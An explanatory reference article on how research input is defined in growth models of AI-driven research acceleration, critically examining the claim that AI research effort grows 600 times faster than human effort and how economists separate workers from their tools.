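# Defining effective research input in models of AI-driven research acceleration

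## What a research input is and why it must be defined

Effective research input is a measure of how much research work people, AI systems and computing power supply together. Mathematical models of technological progress relate this input to the speed of progress. Economists built the first of these models to explain why incomes in rich countries keep rising. AI researchers and forecasters have since used them to study how much AI progress would speed up, if at all, as AI systems do more of the research that goes into building AI.

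Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that one would follow from a machine better than people at every intellectual task, because such a machine would also be better at designing machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits the mechanism into two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. This workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

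Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on a few numbers, whose values depend on how research input is defined. An AI laboratory has staff, AI systems that do some of the work, and chips for running experiments. The models require a single figure for all three, here called R, but there is no obvious way to weight them, so people who agree on every fact about a laboratory can still disagree about its R.

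### The idea production function

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and modified one of the models to fit the record. In the notation of this reference, his equation reads:

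dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which usually means productivity for a whole economy and software efficiency for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 because that time fell 700-fold. The pace of progress, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time. The constant δ represents the productivity of a unit of research.

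The exponent λ is the duplication penalty. Two teams working at the same time may run the same experiment or spend time coordinating, so doubling the input R usually less than doubles the pace. With λ at 0.75, twice the input gives about 1.7 times the pace, and ten times the input gives about 5.6 times.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the pace of progress into a percentage growth rate:

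growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β were zero, a constant research staff would produce constant percentage growth forever. When β is above zero, each advance increases the research needed for the next percentage gain. Some papers instead use φ, which equals 1 − β. Jones (2021) says in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he has gone back and forth between the two in his own work.

Steady growth therefore needs ever more research. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of A, or:

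growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

If λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, their ratio is one half, and each doubling of technology requires four times as much research input. Computer chips are the best-known real case. According to Jones, doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The ratio λ/β, written r, is called "returns to research effort", or "returns to software research" when the technology is AI software. In the economy Jones had in mind, growth in R ultimately comes from population growth, because researchers are people and the share of people who can do research has an upper limit.

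### When technology feeds back into research

AI changes that last step. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power C, and let A stand for how much AI labour each unit of computing power yields. The supply of research is then R = C · A. Ord substitutes this into the Jones equation:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, even with hardware and human staff held fixed. Researchers call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. The simplest condition for an explosion is therefore that r = λ/β is above 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

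Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches the same condition with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two systems need three months for the first and four systems need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows because the number of papers required triples each time while the workforce only doubles. This corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

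Suppose instead that each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months, and so on. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Here r is about 1.7, and the times add up to 8 months, by which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress. The boundary between the two cases is r = 1, where the number of papers needed doubles each time along with the workforce, so every doubling takes two months.

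Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration in terms of elasticities, a form that also applies to more complicated models. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Better technology affects the pace of progress in two ways: directly, with elasticity 1 − β, and through the larger AI workforce, with elasticity λ. Progress accelerates if the two add up to more than 1, which again means λ > β. Elasticities need not stay constant, they add, so a real acceleration could start and later end. Their analysis also covers a possibility missing from Good's argument, that a machine may design a better machine without causing an explosion because the improvement is too small to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

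The infinity should not be taken literally. Ord doubts that anyone in the field does; the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality at some earlier date, perhaps after a very large rise in A. He also objects to what A measures. Doubling efficiency gives twice as many copies of the same researcher, each no smarter than before, so the model describes explosive growth in labour but not in intelligence. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. That seems right, but the bound holds only if the extra copies add to R in proportion to their number, which the substitution R = C · A assumes.

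### The level of an input and its growth rate

In the equation, the level of R, together with A, determines how fast technology is advancing now, and the growth rate of R determines whether that speed can last.

If an organisation doubles its research input once and then stops hiring, with λ at 0.75 its technology at first grows about 1.7 times as fast. As the technology improves, the effect of β brings the growth rate back towards what the continuing growth of R can support. The organisation ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had, but no permanently faster growth, which economists call a level effect.

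Level effects can last a long time. Jones calculates that an economy initially growing at 2% a year, with a long-run rate of 1%, takes 14 years to lose half of a temporary boost if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. A forecast about the next few years can therefore depend almost entirely on a jump in the level of R, even where the long run depends on R's growth rate.

Growth rates also mislead when the starting level is small. Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of one more. If the AI contribution grows 25-fold in a year while the human staff stays the same, AI research grows by 2,400%, but total research grows by only 2.4%, from 1,001 to 1,025 researcher-equivalents. A comparison of growth rates is therefore informative only alongside the two levels. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a prominent argument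 for rapid acceleration that starts from the observation that AI cognitive labour is growing hundreds of times faster than human cognitive labour. The paper applies this argument to the time when the AI total begins to rival the human one, and the argument depends on that condition.

### How easily one input replaces another

So far, R has either added the work of AI systems to that of people or counted AI work alone. Both treatments assume that a unit of AI work can replace a unit of human work wherever it is needed. The history of research tools gives reason to doubt this. Jones notes that a simple model of automated research predicts faster growth as machines take over more research tasks, and that microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have been taking over such tasks for a century or more. Yet growth in the United States has not sped up. Jones concedes that it might have slowed without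 those tools, but one explanation he favours is that research tasks complement each other, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the rest.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. Most models build it in through a formula with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For human labour H and AI labour X it reads:

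R = [a · H^ρ + (1 − a) · X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much human labour counts. When σ is infinite, ρ equals 1 and the formula is a weighted sum, so enough of either input can fully replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes a product, H^a · X^(1−a). When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps R, so however large X grows, R cannot exceed a^(1/ρ) times H.

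Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that the computer on a desk today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, while the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. If the person is H and the computer is X in the formula, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, then increasing X 100 million-fold while H stays at 1 would raise output 50 million-fold if σ were infinite, 10,000-fold if σ were 1, and slightly less than twofold if σ were 0.5.

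Everyday experience is much closer to the last of these. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The example is limited because no desktop computer of the past fifty years could choose the matrix. An AI system that chooses well is a different kind of input, and a value of σ that fits old computers may not fit it. How much of the choosing AI systems can do is an empirical question, and the formula includes the answer only implicitly, in the values of a and σ.

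### What the equation leaves open

The Jones equation does not specify what R counts. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes several ways to choose a poor measure. A count of researchers in a software field leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which may also have grown and contributed to progress. A count can also be too narrow or too broad. For computer chess, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from almost nothing. Measuring spending doesn't solve the problem, because when spending doubles, part of the increase may go to higher wages or less productive recruits.

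According to Erdil and colleagues, the data are often insufficient to determine which measure of R is best. A measure should at least predict progress better than the assumption that research effort has no effect (λ = 0), and often no available measure does.

The definition of R matters because r is usually estimated by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R. If software efficiency grows at 60% a year, an analyst whose measure of R grows at 40% gets an r of 1.5 and forecasts explosive growth. A colleague who looks at the same progress but includes computing power in R finds that R grows at 80%, gets an r of 0.75, and forecasts that growth will slow. An r estimated with one definition of R therefore cannot safely be used in a forecast that relies on another.

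Representing research input as a single number is itself a substantive assumption. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if research is one homogeneous stock, then enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and most people who have managed researchers would probably agree.

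### The example laboratory

An invented laboratory lets us compare definitions on the same facts. It employs 1,000 human researchers, and its AI systems do as much research as another 1,000 people would, or 1,000 researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the work of an average member of the human staff at the start of the year. The laboratory has separate stocks of experiment compute, which it uses to test ideas, and inference compute, which runs the AI systems that come up with them. Over the year, more efficient software and more inference compute raise the AI systems' work to 25,000 researcher-equivalents. The laboratory hires nobody and adds no experiment compute.

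| | Start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI supply, in researcher-equivalents | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Experiment compute (start = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| R by simple addition | 2,000 | 26,000 |

The most direct definition of research input, R, adds people and researcher-equivalents together. By this definition, R rises 13-fold, from 2,000 to 26,000. If λ is 0.75, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 13^0.75, or about 6.8.

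This figure does not account for ideas getting harder to find. If the laboratory's technology had doubled over the year and β were 0.5, the percentage growth rate would have risen about 4.8-fold instead. Simple addition also treats σ as infinite and leaves out experiment compute, which did not grow. Other definitions of R would give very different answers from the same facts.

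## The claim that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort

The 25-fold rise in the example laboratory's AI work comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the supply of AI researchers could grow. They compare this with 4% annual growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster. From this they argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

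### What counts as AI research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort at any given time as the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution if frontier AI did not exist. "Remote" limits the comparison to work that someone can do at a computer.

Under the paper's definition, AI reaches parity when it adds as much to research output as doubling the number of human researchers would. After that, AI research effort doubles each time the number of human researchers it is equivalent to doubles. Parity might look unspectacular, since doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress.

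They also describe parity as a matter of ability: AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work in research that people can do. Parity in output could arrive without parity in ability. For example, AI systems that write code very fast but choose experiments badly might double a field's output and still leave people with work that more copies of the AI could not take over. Growth would then slow soon afterwards. The forecast of rapid growth after parity therefore depends on parity in ability.

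The number of copies looks like the smaller obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million human researchers. The memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of reports from the research institute Epoch AI. But most of those agents would be doing other work, and one agent may not be equivalent to one researcher.

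### From cheaper models to 25 times as many copies

The calculation starts with the falling price of running language models. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). By early 2025, the small model Llama 3.1 8B cost about $0.04 per million tokens and scored higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this 500-fold fall in under three years to a factor of 10 a year.

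Inference compute also grows, by an estimated factor of 2.5 a year. The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, not counting Google's own chips. The estimate was cross-checked against the revenue of AI companies, which was growing two- to threefold a year while each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* (2026) supports the estimate, with the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

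If running a model of the same ability takes a tenth as much computing power as before, and a laboratory has 2.5 times as much computing power, it can run 25 times as many copies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse state three further assumptions to convert the number of copies into research effort. They assume that the share of inference compute that goes to research stays constant, and that all the extra computing power goes into running more copies rather than letting each copy think for longer. They also assume that research effort rises in line with the number of copies, which they call reasonable, though they allow room for disagreement.

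The assumption of a constant share looks too cautious for at least one company. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That is faster than any plausible growth in the total supply, though it cannot last long, since a year of monthly doublings would be a 4,000-fold increase. The assumption about copies is much harder to defend, because 25 times as many copies may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments.

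MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless think 25 is probably too low. Laboratories can use better training to make AI researchers smarter instead of increasing their number, and in some human fields the best researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. As an example, they cite a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four strong players suggested. They also point out that most practical uses of AI rely on near-frontier models, which suggests that users value ability above numbers.

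Ability probably does matter this much, but the chess match also casts doubt on measuring research effort by counting copies. If tens of thousands of weaker players could not make up for one Kasparov, then multiplying the copies of a fixed model by 25 may add far less than 25 times the research.

Their other reason is that models also improve after their main training, through better prompting and the use of tools, for example. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements added another factor of 3 a year, which would raise 25 to 75. This probably counts some progress twice. The factor of 10 is based on the fall in price between two finished products, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, so it already includes any later training that raised the cheaper model's score.

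### Where the 4% comes from

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this down to 4%. Elsewhere they cite a roughly 20-fold rise between 1930 and 2020, which is 3.4% a year. They treat 4% as a ceiling because the number of researchers cannot indefinitely outgrow the population, which grows by only about 1% a year.

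The 4% figure measures growth in what Bloom and colleagues call the "effective number of researchers", which they derive from research spending rather than a headcount. The AI figure is based on how many copies of a fixed model the available chips could run. The claim therefore compares what societies have spent on research with an estimate of what AI companies could run if they chose to. It also leaves out the tools that human researchers use, which is the basis of a separate objection.

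### 600 times or 82 times

The figure of 600 comes from dividing one percentage by another. A 25-fold increase is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600. But a ratio of percentages depends on the length of time over which one measures the growth. Here are the same two trends over different periods:

| Period | Growth in AI research effort | Growth in human researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
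| One month | 31% | 0.33% | 94 |
| Three months | 124% | 0.99% | 125 |
| One year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 |
| Ten years | 9.5 quadrillion % | 48% | 200 trillion |

The figure of 600 depends on measuring growth over one year. Compounding increases the faster trend's percentage growth far more than the slower one's, so a longer period always gives a larger ratio.

Continuous growth rates avoid the problem because their ratio is the same whatever the period. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 3.22 for AI (ln 25) and 0.039 for people (ln 1.04), a ratio of about 82. Doubling times give the same ratio, since AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and the number of human researchers doubles every 17.7 years. The formula for steady growth in the Jones model also uses continuous rates.

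A ratio of 82 is still huge, and for many purposes the difference between 82 and 600 would not matter, but it does affect how much error the argument can tolerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI progress could slow by a factor of 100 and total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before. That is right in percentages, since one hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, six times the human rate. If AI and human research labour were equal, with AI labour growing at 24% and human labour at 4%, the total would grow at 14%.

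The claim fails in continuous rates. One hundredth of 3.22 is 0.032, or about 3.3% a year, which is slower than the growth of the human workforce. Dividing the continuous rate is also the more natural reading of "slow by a factor of 100", since a process running at a hundredth of its speed takes a hundred times as long. A 25-fold rise would then take a century instead of a year. A tenfold slowdown would still leave AI research effort growing at 38% a year, about eight times the human rate in continuous terms.

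Some slowdown is quite likely. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that scaling alone might plausibly bring less and less impressive results. It cites signs that returns to the main phase of training are diminishing faster than they used to, and notes that gains from reasoning-specific training, which now account for much of the improvement, must also slow eventually.

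A forecast that uses either ratio also needs the starting levels of AI and human effort. The example laboratory hires no new staff, so its human effort does not grow and the ratio of growth rates is infinite in either unit, but its R rises only 13-fold.

### Efficiency without the cheaper chips

Using the tenfold yearly fall in prices creates a different problem. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and partly because competition lowers sellers' profits. Lower profits do not let anyone run more copies on the same chips. Cheaper chips do help a laboratory buy more computing power, but the 2.5-fold growth in inference compute already includes those purchases, so multiplying 10 by 2.5 counts the effect of cheaper chips twice.

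Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks to calculate the price of completing a whole test. This is a better measure than the price per token because newer reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer. They then estimated how fast the price of a test fell for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

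The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 on competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of shrinking profits. Anyone can download and host these models, so competition should already keep their prices near cost. For these models, the factors were 4.6 and 4.7. They then divided both factors by 1.43, because the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by about 30% a year. That left factors of 3.2 for science and 3.3 for mathematics.

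With 3.2 in place of 10, the AI population grows about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. In continuous rates, this is 53 times the human growth rate. The 90% confidence interval for the science figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8, which would put annual growth in the AI population between about 4-fold and 17-fold, still well below 25-fold.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues used all open-weight models instead of only the best value ones, the price of a given science score, after adjusting for hardware, rose slightly. But before any adjustment for hardware or competition, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. If research needs the stronger models, 3.2 may be too low. An earlier draft by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 10. Most of the much larger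 figures in circulation are for prices per token, with no correction for hardware or competition. Epoch AI, for example, found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* independently supports a figure close to 3.2. In the main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse support their factor of 10 with the rule of thumb that doubling the effective compute used in training roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. Effective training compute was growing at least tenfold a year, so running costs should fall tenfold. The note gives a less favourable rule for language models. Developers get the best results by enlarging a model and its training data together, so halving the running cost takes about four times the effective training compute. Tenfold growth then cuts running costs by a factor of the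 square root of 10, or about 3.2. The close match with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is partly luck, because their interval is wide, but it makes a true figure near 10 harder to believe.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the factor of 3 and attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If that is correct, cheap models will keep improving only while developers keep training better large ones, and running costs would also fall more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

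The factor of 2.5 for inference compute could be too low. Using an index that accounts for chips' memory and the links between them, Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone. Multiplying 4.6 by 3.2 gives about 15. That is probably an overestimate, because if chips are improving this fast at running agents, hardware caused part of the price fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms.

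All these figures are for a fixed level of ability. The cost of running the best available model has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. If a laboratory always used the newest model for its research, the computing power needed for each task would grow faster than the laboratory's supply, so it would have smarter but fewer AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse may well be right that this is the better choice, but the number of copies would then no longer measure the laboratory's gain.

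In the example laboratory, 8-fold growth takes the AI systems from 1,000 researcher-equivalents to 8,000. Including the 1,000 people, R rises 4.5-fold, from 2,000 to 9,000, and with λ at 0.75 the pace of progress rises 3.1-fold. Under 25-fold growth, R rose 13-fold and the pace of progress rose 6.8-fold.

### From research effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert research effort into technological progress using the Jones equation for the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 taken from Bloom and colleagues. On the historical path, the number of researchers grows 4% a year, which supports productivity growth of 1.25% a year. A "century in a decade" means as much progress in ten years as in a hundred years on this path.

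They calculate the research effort this would take in two steps. Immediately making progress ten times faster requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then also get harder to find at ten times the rate, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to hold the new pace. Ten years of 40% growth is a 29-fold increase, and 21.5 times 29 is about 620, which is why they require a rise of at least 600-fold.

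The confusion between percentages and continuous rates also occurs here, this time in favour of MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion. A century of 4% growth multiplies the number of researchers by 50, not 29, so research effort must grow 50-fold during the decade on top of the initial jump, for a total increase of about 1,090-fold. If effort instead grows smoothly, with no jump on the first day, much of it arrives late in the decade, and the required increase is about 2,600-fold, or 119% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the required rate at around 100% a year, which by the same equation would produce about 82 years of progress.

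These corrections are small compared with the growth they expect. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and there is no software intelligence explosion. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and inference compute doubles, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year and about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress. In their aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing, a software intelligence explosion begins, and research effort continues to grow 25-fold a year.

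The argument so far counts only thinking, but MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs laboratory equipment, physical labour and experiments that take a fixed time, such as drug trials. They give several reasons why these needs would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Mathematics, computer science and fields that can rely on simulation could advance much faster than others. AI thinking would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most informative experiments. AI systems could also master many fields at once and connect them.

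To account for physical inputs, the paper replaces R with C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is cognitive work and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponent 0.7 reflects labour's share of American research spending. If P does not grow, making progress ten times faster takes 3.7 times more cognitive work than before, and cognitive work must then grow 43% faster to sustain the pace. In its main argument, the paper rounds this to a tenfold higher requirement, 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

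Solving the equation for a decade of steady growth gives the number of years of ordinary progress that each growth rate would deliver:

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Cognitive work only | Physical inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold (their current rate) | 670 years | 440 years |
| 8-fold (efficiency net of hardware) | 400 years | 250 years |
| 5-fold (their conservative scenario) | 280 years | 170 years |
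| 3.2-fold (conservative, with the square-root rule) | 180 years | 100 years |

The last row applies the less favourable rule from MacAskill and Moorhouse's own note, under which a 2.5-fold gain in effective training compute makes models only about 1.6 times cheaper to run. With physical inputs fixed as well, the decade brings almost exactly a century of progress. They write that even the conservative projection leaves orders of magnitude more growth than the argument needs, but in this row there is no surplus. Still, holding all laboratory equipment constant for ten years is a harsh assumption, and replacing 25 with 8 does not by itself threaten the conclusion.

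The form of the equation matters more than the growth rate. In C^0.7 · P^0.3, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If σ were 0.5, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a fixed stock of equipment would limit R to 3.3 times its starting level and the pace of progress to about 2.5 times, however many AI researchers there were. In the example laboratory, where experiment compute is the fixed input, even the milder constraint with σ at 1 lowers the rise in the pace of progress from 6.8-fold to 3.8-fold, or from 3.1-fold to 2.2-fold if AI work grows 8-fold.

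MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with another alternative, in which researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel. The growth rate of technology then rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to it. They calculate that a ten-million-fold increase would raise growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or 13 times faster, but only by the end of the decade. Growth would average about 10.6% over the ten years, enough for roughly 70 years' worth of progress. This version does not include any effect of ideas getting harder to find. With that effect added, they concede, the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear.

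## The objection that human researchers' tools were left out

The 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort reflects both more chips and better software. In 2025 James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, objected that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes no matching adjustment for people. Human researchers also get faster computers and better tools every year, but the paper compares the AI figure with only a 4% rise in their number. Fodor added that the parts of the AI figure depend on each other, since companies would probably spend less on chips if algorithms improved more slowly.

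The 4% figure comes from dividing research spending by wages, so it is not quite the headcount Fodor took it for. It includes money spent on equipment, but not improvements in what that money buys. If a team replaces its computers with ones twice as fast at the same price, its measured research input does not increase.

The paper's definition supports Fodor's main point. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe human research effort as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. But their table comparing AI and human effort includes only the number of researchers on the human side, which grows at 4%.

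### Replies to Fodor

One reader doubted that more computing power would help human researchers much, since a shortage of it seems to hold them back far less than it holds back AI systems. Fodor replied that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to benefit from computing power because they can use it to analyse data and run experiments, and that human researchers can use it for the same things. He also expected AI tools to make human researchers more productive.

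Another reader thought that people would benefit from AI tools too, but named two advantages of AI that better tools cannot give them. AI systems can think faster, by a factor the reader guessed was between 50 and 1,000. Their numbers can also grow explosively, because a company with more chips or better software can run more AI researchers at once, while a new human researcher takes decades to raise and educate.

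One of the paper's two authors also replied to Fodor's critique. He agreed that nobody can assume current trends will continue, and that high benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to real work. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at perhaps 40%. He did not address the complaint about mismatched counts, but he made the related point that if AI does 20% of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher speeds up by at most 25%, because the other 80% takes as long as before.

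If AI assistants reduce the time for a fifth of the work to almost nothing, 1,000 researchers can do what 1,250 did before. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, AI research effort is then 250 researcher-equivalents. Crediting the human researchers with the same gain would count it twice, so Fodor's objection applies only to other tools, such as ordinary computers and laboratory instruments.

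The example also shows why it matters whether AI works as a tool or as a researcher. Those 250 researcher-equivalents cannot become 6,250 the next year, however many copies of the assistant the chips could run, because people still have to do the remaining 80% of the work.

### How economists separate workers from their tools

Economists have long had to decide how much of a worker's output to credit to the worker. Their usual method, growth accounting, goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. For an economy with two inputs, it uses this equation:

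growth of output = (labour's cost share × growth of labour) + (capital's cost share × growth of capital) + residual

The cost shares serve as estimates of elasticities. A firm that minimises its costs hires until the last hour of work adds as much value as it costs. If doubling every input also doubles output, labour's share of cost then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which 1% more labour would raise output. Growth that the measured inputs do not explain is the residual, also called total factor productivity.

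For example, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), American businesses outside farming increased their capital input by 2.7% in 2025 and their labour input by 1.1%. Combined input grew by 1.7%, which implies that capital had a weight of a little under 40%. Output grew by 2.6%, leaving a residual of 0.8% (the figures are rounded).

Solow called the residual "technical change", meaning any shift in the relation between inputs and output. The economist Moses Abramovitz was less confident about what it contained and called it "a measure of our ignorance", according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*.

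Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that much of the growth in output looked unexplained because inputs were measured badly. They began with a simple count of American workers and capital between 1945 and 1965, which explained 52.4% of output growth. Then they corrected the prices of buildings and machines, allowed for hours worked and for how heavily firms used their machines, and weighted each kind of capital by the cost of its services. These corrections barely changed their estimate of output growth, but inputs now explained 82.7% of it, and the unexplained residual fell from 1.6% a year to about 0.6%.

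They applied the same principle to labour. Adding up hours treats an hour of a surgeon's work as equal to an hour of a porter's. A labour-quality index instead weights the growth in each group's hours by the group's share of total pay. Suppose graduates and other workers put in equal hours, but graduates earn twice as much. If graduates then work 10% more hours and the others' hours don't change, total hours rise by 5%, but labour input rises by about 6.7%.

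*Changes in the Composition of Labor for BLS Multifactor Productivity Measures* describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labour input in the United States. The Bureau sorts workers by age, education and sex, multiplies each group's growth in hours by its share of total wages, and adds up the results. The difference between this sum and the growth in total hours is the change in "labour composition". From 1987 to 2014, hours grew by 0.8% a year and composition by 0.4%, so labour input grew by 1.2%.

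Adjusting hours for workers' skill can turn a fall in an industry's labour input into a rise. Hours in American semiconductor manufacturing fell by 1.4% in 2021, but labour input rose by 0.9% by the measure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental Labor Composition for Detailed Industries* (2023), because highly skilled staff were returning after the first year of the pandemic.

An index of this kind can rise even when no worker becomes more skilled. Labour composition across American business rose by 2.8% in 2020, mainly because less skilled workers lost their jobs. An AI laboratory that switched off its weaker models would raise the average quality of its AI workforce in the same way, while doing less work in total.

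### How far to adjust for quality

If better tools count towards human researchers' effective input, it is hard to say what else should count, since better textbooks, search engines and theories also make researchers more productive.

Edward Denison, an economist who disputed Jorgenson and Griliches's findings, saw a similar danger in their approach. New knowledge raises output by making workers or machines more productive. If an economist counts every such gain as an increase in the quantity of labour or capital, knowledge no longer appears as a source of growth. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that Denison had misread them, because an index built that way would make productivity growth zero by definition and theirs did not.

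Their own rule was stricter. They gave the example of measuring fuel by weight or by heat content. Heat content is the better unit if the usefulness of an extra unit of heat from coal always stays proportional to the usefulness of an extra unit of heat from oil. Evidence on relative prices can settle whether it does. Without new evidence of this kind, they wrote, the choice of unit is arbitrary.

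The same test applies to the researcher-equivalent. If an AI system does the work of ten people today, the unit is sound only if that ratio holds with 25 times as many AI systems, or twice as many chips for experiments, and nobody has shown that it does. Coding agents may do the work of many programmers while there is a backlog of code to write, but of far fewer once researchers are waiting for experiments to finish.

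A broader measure of R would not necessarily improve the forecast either. If R included everything that makes researchers more productive, it would grow exactly as fast as their results, and the idea production function could no longer explain anything.

### A ledger for people and AI systems

Setting out the same four entries for people and AI systems makes it easier to see what each count includes.

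| | Human researchers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | People and the hours they work | Inference compute |
| Skill | Education and experience | Training |
| Tools | Computers, instruments, experiment compute | Experiment compute, search and coding software |
| Shared knowledge | Published methods and results | The same, plus methods for running more copies on each chip |

An AI system can't do any work without inference compute, whereas a human researcher who gets a faster computer has a better tool but is still one researcher. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in inference compute therefore counts as growth in the number of AI workers, and Fodor's objection does not apply to it. The reader who stressed how quickly a company can copy AI systems was right about this entry.

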